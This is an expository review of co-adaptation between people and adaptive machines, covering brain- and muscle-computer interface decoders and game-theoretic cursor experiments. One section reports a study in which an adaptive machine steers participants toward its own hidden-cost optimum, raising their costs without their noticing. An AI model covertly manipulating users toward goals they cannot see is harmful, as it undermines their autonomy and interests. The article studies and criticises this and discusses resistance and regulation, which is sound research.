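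The estimate can also change while the user's rule stays the same. For example, a user's signal might equal the distance to the target but never exceed 1. If the typical distance is 2, the regression gives a slope of 0.5. If a better decoder keeps the cursor within a distance of 1, the slope becomes 1, and the user appears to have learned. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, which would help separate the user's response from the effects of the changing situation. Longer experiments that reset the decoder less often would also help.

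The case for adaptation is stronger when people are limited in what they can learn. If the designer overestimates what a person can learn, a pre-computed decoder depends on signals the person never produces, whereas an adaptive one can shift its weights to the signals the person does produce. But it may shift too early, adapting to signals that come easily in the first hour and removing the person's reason to learn better ones that take days to master.

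The search is manageable for Kalman filters. Merel, Pianto and colleagues ran it with up to 200 channels controlling three dimensions, and different random starting points led to different encoder-decoder pairs with the same loss. They leave nonlinear decoders to future work. Joint learning would have to search the same space with fewer and noisier steps, because a decoder that updates quickly reacts to noise and one that updates slowly lags behind as the person tries new strategies. The one advantage of joint learning is that it works with the actual person rather than a model of one.

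### Drift and the cost of learning

The clearest reason to change the machine is that signals change. If the noise levels of the two channels in the example swap after the person has learned the pre-computed decoder, the error rises from 0.2 to 0.68. The decoder reads only the channel that has become noisy, and the person cannot affect that noise. Sending a somewhat stronger signal would lower the error to 0.64 at best. Refitting the decoder to the person's signals eventually lowers it to 0.4. Recalculating the best pair returns it to 0.2, once the person has learned to use the other channel.

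This supports updating the decoder, but not continuously. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, occasional updates lead to signs of skill similar to those seen with fixed decoders, even as the neural signals gradually drift. Retraining the whole decoder every day with a new selection of signals disrupts learning. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that turn brain activity into speech, describes the same tension. Performance often declines between sessions if the decoder doesn't track changes in the recordings or in the user's fatigue, medication and strategy, but rapid updates can undo what the user has learned. The review favours cautious updates that account for the decoder's uncertainty.

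Time matters even without drift, since a user has to live with the errors made while learning. Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, therefore compares total losses over T trials. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, co-adaptation beats a given fixed decoder if

co-adaptive loss + ℓM√(2T log(2/δ)) < lowest expected loss with the fixed decoder

where ℓ measures how much one changed outcome can alter the total loss, and M how strongly outcomes depend on earlier ones. If each trial simply counts as right or wrong and trials are independent, both are 1 at best. Over 1,000 trials and with 95 per cent confidence, the co-adaptive pair must then make at least 86 fewer errors than the fixed decoder's expected minimum. Learning makes trials depend on each other, and with M = 10 the required margin would be 859 errors out of 1,000.

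Rabadi concedes that the right-hand side of the condition is generally unknown. Merel's team claimed in 2015 that co-adaptation cannot be better than the best fixed decoder. The condition does not contradict this, because its fixed decoder can be a bad one. Rabadi summarises the 2015 result differently, as showing that co-adaptation is at least as good as a fixed decoder.

*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* proposes as a law that the gains from co-adaptation fall to zero as the information passing from person to machine approaches the capacity of the recorded signals. If this is right, joint learning and a well-learned fixed decoder that uses the same signals have the same upper limit, and adaptation can only help people reach it sooner. However, the framework assumes steady improvement under "effective learning conditions" and does not derive it.

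### A simulation that favours adaptation

In *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, De Santis (2021) claims that co-adaptation is better than learning by the user alone. She simulates an interface that turns arm movements into cursor movements. Eight sensor readings control two cursor coordinates, so many arm movements have no effect on the cursor. Neither the simulated user nor the interface has a target to reach.

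The user draws movements from a probability distribution and gets a reward equal to the share of each movement's power that reaches the cursor. For example, a movement at 60 degrees to the direction that the interface reads earns a reward of a quarter. After each movement, the user shifts the distribution towards it at a rate of η times the reward, so movements that work well become more common. The interface either stays fixed or rotates towards the user's most common movement directions at a rate γ.

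De Santis tried 20 values of each rate, from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 50 readings a second, the lowest rate gives a memory of about 200 seconds and the highest about a fifth of a second, though the user's memory is longer when rewards are low. She ran each of the 400 combinations 20 times, for 40,000 steps, or about 13 minutes of use. To check the user model, she also ran it on recordings of ten real people. With the best-fitting rate, 0.0013, its estimates of the angle between their movements and the interface were off by about 12 degrees.

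That angle is the main measure of success. On average, it stayed at 40 degrees or more with a fixed interface, compared with 11.5 degrees with an adaptive one and 0.9 degrees when the user and the interface learned at the same rate. Co-adaptation did worst when a very slow learner had a fast-changing interface or a very fast learner had a slow-changing one. De Santis recommends an interface rate of about 0.001 as a cautious choice.

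However, the measure favours the adaptive interface. An interface that rotates towards the user's movements will reduce the angle even if the user learns nothing, and the simulation has no condition in which only the interface learns. The fixed interface came from a recording of random arm movements, and nobody had optimised it for a user who would learn it.

De Santis and Merel's team also ask different questions. Merel's team ask how good a pair can become at a known task once the person has learned the decoder perfectly. De Santis asks how well an imperfect learner and an interface fit each other after a few minutes, with no known task. In her model, a user could earn the full reward with any fixed interface by moving only in the directions the interface reads. The remaining 40 degrees therefore come from the simulated user's incomplete learning, not from a limit of fixed interfaces. The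 gap was smaller when the user sampled each movement independently instead of continuing smoothly from the last, so poor exploration caused part of it.

*Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2020), an earlier experiment with people, shows how much a better fit helps in practice. Ten people used a fixed interface and ten used an adaptive one for 18 minutes of reaching for targets. The angle fell from 61 to 27 degrees in the adaptive group and from 60 to 46 in the fixed group, where the change was not quite significant. The adaptive group was also closer to the target two seconds into each movement, even when the cursor had been invisible until then.

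But the groups did not differ significantly in their scores or the time they needed to reach targets. Both also had an average error of 1.4 centimetres in a new task, following a moving target. People in the fixed group whose movements fitted the interface poorly compensated by moving their arms more. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi point out that someone with paralysis may not be able to do that, so adaptation could matter more for the patients these interfaces are meant for than for the healthy volunteers in the study.

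## What happens when the person's goal and the machine's goal differ

When only one party learns, no small change would improve a stable outcome. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that this guarantee disappears when several parties learn and each one's result depends on what the others do. The problem is mild if the parties' goals are nearly the same. In Madduri's game, for example, the person and the decoder both adapt to reduce the same tracking error, and their goals differ only in whose effort they count. But a machine can also serve a goal that its user does not share. A manufacturer might program an electric bicycle to conserve its battery, while the rider wants to pedal with less effort.

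### Four kinds of equilibrium

The rider chooses how hard to pedal, and the bicycle's controller sets how much power to add. In a Nash equilibrium, each choice is the best one given the other, and neither party accounts for how the other would react to a change.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party leads by anticipating how the other will react. For example, a rider who has noticed that the motor adds power when they pedal harder allows for this when deciding how hard to pedal, and the controller then follows. If both parties correctly predict each other's reactions, they have reached a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, or consistent conjectures for short.

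A reverse Stackelberg equilibrium also has a leader, but the leader chooses a rule instead of an action. For example, the controller might add power in a fixed ratio to pedalling, chosen so that a rider acting in their own interest pedals exactly as much as the battery goal requires.

In the formulas, h and m now stand for the actions of the person and the machine, not their gains, and c_H and c_M are the costs that each tries to keep low. R_M(h) is the machine's rule for responding to the person, and R_H(m) is the person's rule for responding to the machine.

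| Equilibrium | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nash | h minimises c_H(h, m) with m held constant, and m minimises c_M(h, m) with h held constant |
| Human-led Stackelberg | h minimises c_H(h, R_M(h)), where R_M is the machine's best response |
| Consistent conjectures | h minimises c_H(h, R_M(h)), m minimises c_M(R_H(m), m), and both parties really follow these rules |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | The machine picks the rule R_M that gives it the lowest c_M, knowing that the person will pick h to minimise c_H(h, R_M(h)) |

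### A game with a hidden partner

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these outcomes lie well apart. The figures here are from the 2023 preprint; the journal Scientific Reports published a version in August 2025. People recruited online moved a cursor sideways, and its position was h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. Software chose a number m that they never saw. A bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants of its own. The costs were

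c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

The Nash equilibrium is where h and m are each the best response to the other. With m held constant, the slope of c_H as h changes is h − m/3 + 2/15. This is zero at the person's best response, h = m/3 − 2/15. The slope of c_M as m changes is m − h, so the machine's best response is to copy the person, m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2.

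In the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses h expecting the machine to match it. Substituting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so m is also 0.2. The same formulas give the costs of every outcome.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
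| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg (the machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| The person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The Nash equilibrium is stable but bad for both parties, since each would have a lower cost at the machine's optimum. Some compromises that aren't equilibria are also better for both. At h = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the person's cost would be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010, both lower than under Nash, human-led Stackelberg or consistent conjectures. The pair would not stay there, because the machine could lower its cost by moving to m = 0.1, and the person could lower theirs by moving to h ≈ −0.07.

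### A faster machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, the machine reduced its own cost by gradient descent, changing m by α(h − m) sixty times a second. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds (values of α), in random order. At the slowest speed above zero, α = 0.003, the machine took about four seconds to close half the gap to the person's position. At α = 1, it matched the person's position immediately.

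With the machine fixed at −0.2, people's positions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction (p = 0.20). With the fastest machine, they did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg prediction (p = 0.49). In each case, they clearly differed from the other equilibrium. The Nash result is less interesting because the experimenters had fixed the machine at its Nash action, so people only had to find their best response. The intermediate speeds show the effect better, because typical play moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine sped up.

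This happens because people judge a movement by its effect on the bar. If someone at the Nash equilibrium moves from −0.2 to −0.1 and the machine stays where it is, the cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going. A fast machine is an easily predicted follower, so the person becomes the leader without knowing the machine is there.

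Whether the machine's speed affects where the pair settles depends on how people learn. If people followed the slope of their cost with m held constant, the machine's speed could change whether the pair converged but not where it settled. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift by simulating a person who tries a small movement, gives the machine time to react and then compares costs.

Largely the same team (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, using actions with one or two coordinates and 30 people for each version. Play again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster. When both parties controlled two coordinates and the machine adapted at a medium speed, people ended up near the midpoint between the two equilibria, and the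 machine's cost was close to zero. The experimenters had placed the machine's optimum exactly at that midpoint, so this speed would not work in general, but the result means that a designer could push play towards the machine's optimum just by tuning its speed.

In addition to their current cost, another 30 people saw a grid of dots around the cursor that showed what the cost would be at nearby positions, with lighter dots for lower costs. This moved play back towards Nash, and people's cost rose at the medium speed. Isa and colleagues calculated the grid for the machine's current action and left out its reaction, so the lighter dots led towards Nash. They attribute the result to people relying on the grid when they find it hard to anticipate the machine. Extra information can therefore leave people worse off if it treats the machine as fixed when it isn't.

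### A machine that predicts the person

In the second experiment, the machine followed a straight-line rule, m = Lh, throughout each 20-second trial and changed the rule between trials. Trials came in pairs. In one trial of each pair the machine used its current rule, and in the other it added a small constant. Dividing the change in the person's typical position by the change in the machine's action gave an estimate of the person's slope, L_H, which is how far the person moves when the machine moves one unit. The machine then adopted its best response to a person with that slope:

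new L = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H)

The machine starts by copying the person, so L = 1. The person's best response to this rule has a slope of −0.2, which makes the new L about 1.17. The best response to the new rule has a different slope, so the machine has to estimate the slope again. In theory, the process converges to consistent conjectures, with L at about 1.35 and L_H at about −0.54.

After ten rounds, both parties' slopes did not differ significantly from these values. Their actions had moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium but had not reached the predicted point.

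Predicting the person's behavior did not help the machine. In theory, the machine's cost more than doubles and the person's falls by a quarter when the pair moves from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the consistent-conjectures equilibrium. The costs in the experiment moved in the same directions. The machine chose each new rule as if the person's slope would stay the same, but each change of rule altered that slope.

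### A machine that steers the person

The third experiment used the same kind of rule but adjusted it differently. The machine tried two slightly different slopes in a pair of trials, measured its own cost in each, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered this cost. It did not estimate the person's cost or predict how the person would respond. For example, if the person responds optimally, the machine's cost is 0.020 when the slope L is 1 and 0.026 when L is 1.1. At the learning rate in the experiment, the machine would then lower the slope to about 0.88.

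Substituting m = Lh into the person's cost shows where this leads:

c_H = (½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (10 − 22L)h/75 + 0.096

When L = 5/11, the middle term is zero, and any movement away from h = 0 makes the bar taller. The person's best action is therefore to stay at 0, which also puts m at 0 and gives the machine its lowest possible cost. The person could do better if the machine still copied every movement, but it no longer does.

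Play moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium to near the machine's optimum within ten rounds. By the end, the person's action (p = 0.07), the machine's action (p = 0.06) and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from their values at the optimum, although the slope still differed significantly from 5/11. These p-values deserve some caution, because the published test statistics and effect sizes imply about ten data points for this experiment, not 20, and a test with so few could easily miss a real difference.

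The result is more convincing because Chasnov and colleagues repeated it in further experiments. They gave the machine a different starting rule (20 people), nine different optima (18 people) and non-quadratic cost functions (20 people), and each time play moved towards the machine's optimum.

Steering raises the person's theoretical cost by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096. That is still a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether the machine has harmed the person depends on which of these is the baseline. People would probably find the change hard to notice, because the bar showed the square root of the cost and would grow by only about 10 per cent, over 20 trials with random starting positions. Across all three experiments and their non-quadratic versions, the median participant rated their own performance at −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). The published ratings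 don't separate steered participants from the others.

This pair was becoming stable in the sense that its behaviour was converging, and the people in it were responding well to everything they could see. An experimenter who measured only whether behaviour had settled would not detect that the person was doing worse than at the start.

### The same method used for the person's benefit

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a game in which the machine tries to reach the combination of actions that is best for the person, without measuring the person's cost. The cost is ½h² + ½m², where h is the person's action and m is the machine's, so the optimum is zero for both. Only the person can see how large the cost is.

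Suppose the machine's first guess is that h = 0.4 and m = 0.5 are best. In one trial, it holds m at 0.5 and the person moves to h = 0, which becomes the new guess for h. In the other trial, the machine moves one unit for every unit the person moves, so that m = 0.5 + (h − 0.4). The person's cost is now lowest at h = −0.05, which brings m down to 0.05, the new guess for m. After that, the error in m halves with every round. Linking the machine's action to the person's lets the person show which m they want by doing what is best for them.

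The machine's guesses approached the optimum in a test with 80 people and eight different wrong starting guesses, and again in three versions with more coordinates and 20 people each. This was an easy case because the person's best h is zero for any constant m, so one round is enough to find it. Isa and colleagues mention that the method also converged in pilot experiments with the costs from the earlier games, but they give no results. Their main reservation is that the experimenters prescribed the cost. In most work with robots, nobody knows the person's true cost, so there is nothing to check the result against, although for someone walking in an exoskeleton, researchers could compare the method with existing ones that measure the person's energy use.

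Other designers try to infer the person's cost function. The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimates how much the person cares about position while they follow a target. Among ten participants, the estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly when the experimenters asked them to be passive. If such a controller treats a tired person's low effort as a sign that they don't mind missing the target, it may help least when help would be most useful.

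### What carries over to other systems

People in these games had one simple, fixed goal and could always see how well they were doing. The machine's method relies on this because it compares two trials and assumes that the person has settled on a best response in both. That took 20 seconds with a cursor, but with effects that people feel only after hours, such as fatigue or regret, each comparison would take far longer, and the person's goal might change in the meantime.

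More complex actions are also an obstacle. The assistive machine tested its slopes one at a time, which took two trials per round with one slope and five with four slopes. When people controlled two coordinates, the experimenters also lengthened the trials from 10 to 25 seconds because participants found the task harder. Isa and Wu's team simulated a game in which the person had 64 coordinates and the machine 128, and speed still moved play between the two equilibria, but that machine only followed its own cost function. Testing slopes one at a time in a game of that size would take 8,193 trials per round, so steering would need a more efficient method.

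The sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and everyone received two dollars regardless of the bar's height. Participants could not see the machine's action or learn its goal. Real users may be able to see what a machine does and stop using it if they dislike the results, but they often know little about its goal either. For example, few users of an assistant trained on user approval could say exactly what its training rewarded. Over weeks, real users would also have time to realize that the machine was reacting to them.

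A person who worked this out could resist, because the machine can steer only people who respond to it. If someone in the steering experiment held the cursor at 0.2 whatever the bar did, the machine's cost would be lowest at L = 1, so it would keep that rule and the person's cost would stay at 0.080. If the machine had already reached L = 5/11, resisting would at first raise the person's cost from 0.096 to 0.112. That cost would then fall slowly as the machine went back to copying.

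People sometimes choose their moves to influence how a learning algorithm will behave later. In *Rage against the machines*, people played over the internet against several standard learning algorithms, without being told which one they faced. Players often tried to influence the algorithm in this way, and they exploited every type except one that imitated successful play. *Deep mechanism design*, which discusses how machine learning could design social and economic rules for people's benefit, identifies a similar weakness in that participants who know a system trains on their behaviour may try to sway the result. Chasnov's team expect that a machine could respond to a person who tries to influence it by reasoning one level higher, and that the person could do the same, without end. They did not see this happen, and suggest that neither side had the computing resources for it.

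Chasnov's team conclude that adaptive machines could use these methods to support decisions or help people with impaired movement. Robots that guide a partner for their shared benefit are a related idea. But the team also conclude that if a machine's goals conflict with people's, society may need to limit such algorithms to protect people's safety, autonomy and well-being. The experiments suggest that a limit on the technique itself would be too broad. The steering machine and the assistive one both varied their responses to see how people reacted, so banning that technique would stop both. The difference was that the assistive machine worked towards the lowest point of the cost that people saw on their screens, while the steering machine lowered a cost of its own that they never saw.

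Replacing the learning machine with a fixed one doesn't remove the conflict either. A fixed machine can't adjust its responses to steer the person, but whoever chooses the value of m determines the lowest cost the person can reach. With m fixed at −0.2, that cost is 0.144, which is higher than the person would theoretically get with any of the adaptive machines. With m fixed at 0.7, the person can reach a cost of zero.

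## Evidence from brain- and muscle-controlled interfaces

The software in the cursor games could read the person's action exactly, but brain- and muscle-controlled interfaces have to infer what the person wants from weak electrical signals. These signals change from day to day, so a decoder that works one day may fail a few days later. Engineers in this field have therefore long had a practical reason to compare adaptive machines with fixed ones.

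Most of these devices run the same loop as the prosthetic hand described earlier, usually with a cursor in place of the hand. Software reduces the recording to a few features, such as the strength of one brain rhythm at one electrode, which the decoder converts into movement. Because the person watches the cursor and changes the next signal to correct its movement, tests on recorded signals predict live performance poorly.

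### Why the signals change

*Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy of a Multi-Day EEG-Based Motor Imagery BCI Training* (Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues, 2019) compares fixed and adaptive decoders and lists several reasons why brain signals at the scalp drift. The electrodes sit in slightly different places each day and make better or worse contact with the skin. People also get bored, frustrated or distracted. With implanted electrodes, the signals of single neurons tend to drift more than signals that combine many neurons.

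Learning is another cause. Practising a skill changes the brain activity that produces it. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues argue that if this also happens with these interfaces, training with a fixed decoder is paradoxical, because acquiring the skill alters the signals the decoder relies on.

Research with implanted electrodes suggests that people and animals can avoid the paradox. Dadarlat and colleagues describe subjects who learned to use a new fixed decoder over several days, improved with practice and after breaks, and could recall the skill later. Their neural activity varied a lot at first, then settled into a stable relationship with the cursor's movement. Feedback probably explains why this variation differs from the changes caused by a displaced electrode. Subjects can repeat brain activity that moves the cursor well, whereas a displaced electrode changes the signal whether or not that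 helps.

### Four days with a fixed or an adaptive decoder

Abu-Rmileh's team had eighteen healthy beginners wear scalp electrodes and imagine squeezing a ball with the left or right hand. The decoder's output controlled the direction and length of a laser beam in a video game, and a trial succeeded if the beam destroyed a target spaceship in time. Participants trained on four consecutive days, completing four runs a day of about six minutes each.

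All 18 participants used an adaptive decoder on day 1. From day 2, nine of them (the fixed group) kept a decoder built from their last two runs on day 1. The other nine (the adaptive group) got a new decoder after every run, built from their two most recent runs. Between the first run of day 2 and the last run of day 4, accuracy rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points in the adaptive group and fell by 2.3 points in the fixed group (p = 0.023).

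This is one of the few direct comparisons in the field, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. The p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of any difference in advance. A two-tailed test would double it to 0.046, and the adaptive group's improvement would no longer be significant (0.08 instead of 0.04). Individual changes varied widely, and only four of the nine people in the adaptive group improved by 10 per cent or more. The fixed group had also finished the first day ahead, at 80 per cent against 75, so it had less room to improve. The experimenters excluded three people who scored below 70 per cent that day, so the results provide little evidence about users who struggle from the start.

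Both groups lost accuracy between one day and the next, and adaptation did not significantly reduce the loss. The adaptive group made up for it by gaining an average of 2.5 points from each run to the next within a day, while the fixed group gained almost nothing. These averages imply that the adaptive group gained about 7.5 points during each day and lost about 5.6 between days.

The measured improvement therefore depends on where the comparison starts and ends. From the start of day 2 to the end of day 4, it includes three days of gains but only two nights of losses. If the first night's loss was as large as the later ones, the adaptive group's improvement since the end of day 1 was closer to 6 points than to 11. The fixed group would have lost about 4 points, so the adaptive decoder would still have done better.

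The experiment did not separate the user's contribution from the decoder's. Abu-Rmileh and colleagues note that every new decoder learned from the same amount of data, so the adaptive group could not have improved just because the software had more examples. They conclude that people's brain activity changed. But a decoder that adjusted to drift in the signals could also have raised the score, even if the user learned nothing. Running the signals from day 4 through the decoder from day 1 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, although recorded signals don't include the corrections users would make in response to that decoder's output.

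### Fourteen people and eight adaptive decoders

The most detailed recent study compares adaptive decoders with each other. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues first released it as a preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026. The details here come from Madduri's thesis, which also contains the two-player model discussed earlier.

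Fourteen people with no known movement disorders each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. The decoder multiplied the 64 signals by a table of weights, D, to set the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. Each trial lasted five minutes and started with random weights, so people had little control at first. They tried various strategies, such as using the wrist as a joystick, opening and closing a fist, pointing a finger or waving the hand.

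About every 18 seconds, the software calculated the weights D* that would have minimised its cost over the preceding 20 seconds. As in Madduri's model, this cost combined the tracking error with a penalty on large weights. The software then moved part of the way to the new weights:

new D = α × old D + (1 − α) × D*

A larger α therefore means slower learning. After three updates, or roughly a minute, the slow decoder (α = 0.75) kept 42 per cent of its starting weights, and the fast one (α = 0.25) kept less than 2 per cent.

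Madduri's team tested two settings each of the learning rate, the penalty and the starting weights. Every participant used all eight combinations in random order, took a five-minute break and used them all again.

| What the team varied | Prediction from the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate: slow or fast | A decoder that learns too fast can keep the pair from settling | Error fell more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001) |
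| Penalty on the decoder's weights: low or high | The pair still settles, but a higher penalty shifts effort to the user | No significant difference in performance (p = 0.33); with the high penalty, users' estimated effort rose and the cursor moved more slowly |
| Starting weights: all positive or all negative | Users end up with opposite links between muscle activity and cursor movement | No significant difference in performance (p = 0.67) and only slight differences in the final pairs |

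The model's predictions about starting weights were mostly wrong. Madduri suggests that people have their own preferred ways of controlling a cursor, which the model does not account for. Its prediction about the learning rate was right, but the model could not give the decoder speed at which problems would start because nobody knew how fast the users learned.

The team also chose the settings after pilot tests, in which an α of 0.25 harmed control, while 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar results. They picked the two penalties partly because neither seemed to affect tracking error. The main experiment therefore confirmed the pilot results on performance, and its finding that the penalty made no difference to the error is not very surprising. The results on how users behaved are more informative.

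The team tracked the users' learning with the encoder estimates described earlier, one for every 20 seconds of data. The estimates reproduced the cursor's position fairly well (average R² = 0.72, where 1 is a perfect fit). Successive encoders differed less as a trial went on, and the total change within a trial shrank over the 16 trials. Both trends are evidence of convergence on the user's side.

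With the fast decoder, the estimated encoders changed less within a trial (p < 0.001), and the pairs ended further from the combination that would give accurate, stable tracking. Madduri suggests that the decoder may have changed too quickly for users to match it. François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the telecommunications company Orange, goes further, concluding that "It's the machine that waits, period" in the company's article *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*.

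The experiment does not support such a general rule. In the pilot tests, a decoder at the middle speed did no worse than the slow one, and no participant used a decoder that waited throughout. Noise may also have contributed to the fast decoder's problems. If every D* contains an independent random error, the decoder retains a share (1 − α)/(1 + α) of that error's variance, which is 0.14 at the slow setting and 0.6 at the fast one. The fast decoder would then carry about four times as much noise variance, even if the user kept up perfectly. Waggoner's proof about encoder estimates is another reason for caution, and he recommends reading such results as findings about the user and decoder together, not the user alone.

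The clearest evidence that the users themselves learned comes from comparing the two halves of the session. Both halves included the same eight conditions, and the decoder retained nothing from earlier trials. Yet people made smaller errors in the second half, both midway through trials and at the end. The improvement must therefore have come from the users, who may have found better movements or produced clearer signals for the decoder to learn from.

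However, the design does not show whether joint learning beats a fixed machine, because all eight decoders adapted. A fixed decoder would have been a serious alternative, because people readily learn even arbitrary links between muscle activity and cursor movement, according to the review *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*. The session also ended the same day, so the study measured convergence over minutes, not retention.

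Gillam (2026) writes in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, the University of Washington's account of the work, that the experiment validated the framework. That claim is fair for the prediction about effort, but too strong for the model as a whole. The US National Science Foundation and Meta Reality Labs Research, whose parent company makes a muscle-sensing wristband, funded the research.

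### Decoders that change how people move

The effort result shows that the person's and the machine's goals also conflict outside artificial games. When Madduri's team penalised the decoder's weights more heavily, the decoder amplified muscle signals less. Users worked harder on average to compensate, but not hard enough to keep the cursor at the same speed. When the decoder was more sensitive, some users reduced their effort and kept their speed, others kept up their effort and moved faster, and the rest did some of each.

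The same setting could reduce effort for someone who tires easily or make a patient in rehabilitation use a muscle more, without necessarily changing the tracking error. A designer who looked only at that error would miss these effects.

The body-machine study by De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, adapted the interface without using the targets at all. The interface converted the two main patterns of arm movement into the two directions of the cursor. It updated its estimate of each pattern, v, with every new reading:

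new v = (1 − η) × v + η × s × (s · v)/|v|

Here s is the latest set of readings minus its running average, and η is the learning rate. The dot product s · v is large when the arms move along the pattern the interface currently reads, and small otherwise. Repeated updates rotate v towards the movements the person makes most. If someone mostly raises both arms together, the interface gradually gets better at reading that movement.

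The group with an adaptive interface reached a closer fit between user and interface than the group with a fixed one. The experiment partly separated the user's learning from the interface's. The fixed group showed what users could do alone, and the adaptive group's interface stopped changing for the last minute of practice and the whole tracking task. Trials with a hidden cursor showed whether people had learned where a movement would take the cursor or only how to correct the movement. Everything happened within about an hour, so the study measured the fit and its transfer to a new task, but not retention from one day to the next.

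De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi draw opposite conclusions for assistance and rehabilitation. Someone who wants to control a wheelchair benefits from an interface that adapts to the movements they find easiest. A patient trying to recover a lost movement needs an interface that leads them away from their habitual movements, because one that adapts to them could make it easier to stop using the weak arm altogether.

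### How often should the decoder change?

The best evidence on retained skill comes from studies using implanted electrodes. Orsborn and colleagues reported in 2014 that skill survived occasional decoder updates. As mentioned earlier, though, daily retraining on newly selected signals disrupts learning.

According to Dadarlat and colleagues, the brain learns an interface by working out which neurons affect the cursor, a problem called credit assignment. Early in training, whole groups of neurons change together. Over several days, the changes concentrate on the neurons that the decoder reads, even when their immediate neighbours play no part, and this process may depend on sleep. This suggests that switching the decoder to a new set of neurons every morning wastes much of that learning, while an occasional adjustment that keeps most of the signals in the same roles lets it continue.

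In *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea over a much longer period. They followed a 30-year-old man with severe weakness in his arms and legs as he trained for the Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. He won its brain-controlled race twice in a row. He steered a vehicle in a computer game by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. To turn on the headlights, he had to produce the two commands one after the other.

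The pilot's team deliberately limited recalibration. They updated the decoder only if at least two of three things happened: the brain signals that best separated his two commands changed, his accuracy fell below 75 per cent, or he reported difficulty controlling the game. When they updated it, they kept the old features wherever possible. After the first calibration in May 2019, they recalibrated four times by early July, and then not until late October 2020. In between, the pilot won his first race and stopped training for a year. When he resumed in September 2020, he used the old decoder for about six weeks before the final adjustment.

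Tortora and colleagues found that the participant's performance improved significantly over time, even though the decoder was updated infrequently. They also measured how much his brain activity varied when he imagined the same movement. This measure tracked his learning better than the usual comparison between the two commands, especially after the break. Since the decoder stayed the same for months at a time, improvement during those months did not come from recalibration.

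There was only one pilot, though, and no comparison with more frequent updates. The rules also make long periods without recalibration look good, because the team would have ended them if performance had collapsed. The gold medals are weak evidence too, because other teams used software that recalibrated automatically but also had different pilots, equipment and training.

| Study | When the decoder changed | What the researchers measured | Did they separate the two learners? |
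|---|---|---|---|
| Madduri | About every 18 seconds, with a complete reset every five minutes | Convergence within a trial | Partly: resets isolated users' learning between the two halves |
| De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi | Continuously for most of 18 minutes | Convergence of the user's movements and the interface | Partly: a fixed group, and a frozen interface at the end |
| Abu-Rmileh and colleagues | After each six-minute run, or never after day 1 | Change in accuracy within and between days | No, although a fixed group gave a baseline |
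| Orsborn and colleagues, as reviewed by Dadarlat and colleagues | Occasionally, over days | Retention of skill | Partly: signs of skill resembled those seen with fixed decoders |
| Tortora and colleagues | Five times in about 18 months | Retention, including a year without practice | Partly: long periods with the same decoder |

How often the decoder is updated does not by itself explain these results. How much of the user's earlier learning each update preserves probably matters more. Abu-Rmileh's software built a new decoder after every run, far more often than once a day, and the adaptive group still did better. But the software kept the same electrodes and the same two frequency bands for each person, and half of the data behind each new decoder had also gone into the previous one. The user's task, producing a different rhythm on each side of the head, stayed much the same, while daily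 retraining on newly selected neurons can change the task.

The two studies of imagined movement also seem to conflict, since beginners with a fixed decoder did not improve over four days, while the Cybathlon pilot improved with one that rarely changed. The difference may be due to when the decoder stopped changing. The beginners' decoder came from their first day, when they had learned little, whereas the pilot's team followed his changing brain signals for two months before they stopped changing the decoder. He also trained for far longer. If that timing explains the difference, it would suggest updating the decoder often at first and rarely later, but no study has compared that schedule with the alternatives.

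Madduri considers the opposite schedule, in which the decoder learns more slowly at first. People try many strategies early in training, so a fast decoder may adapt to one they are about to abandon. Her colleague Annika Pfister tested decoders whose learning rate changed with the user's progress, but Madduri still regards it as an open question whether the decoder should speed up or slow down as the user improves.

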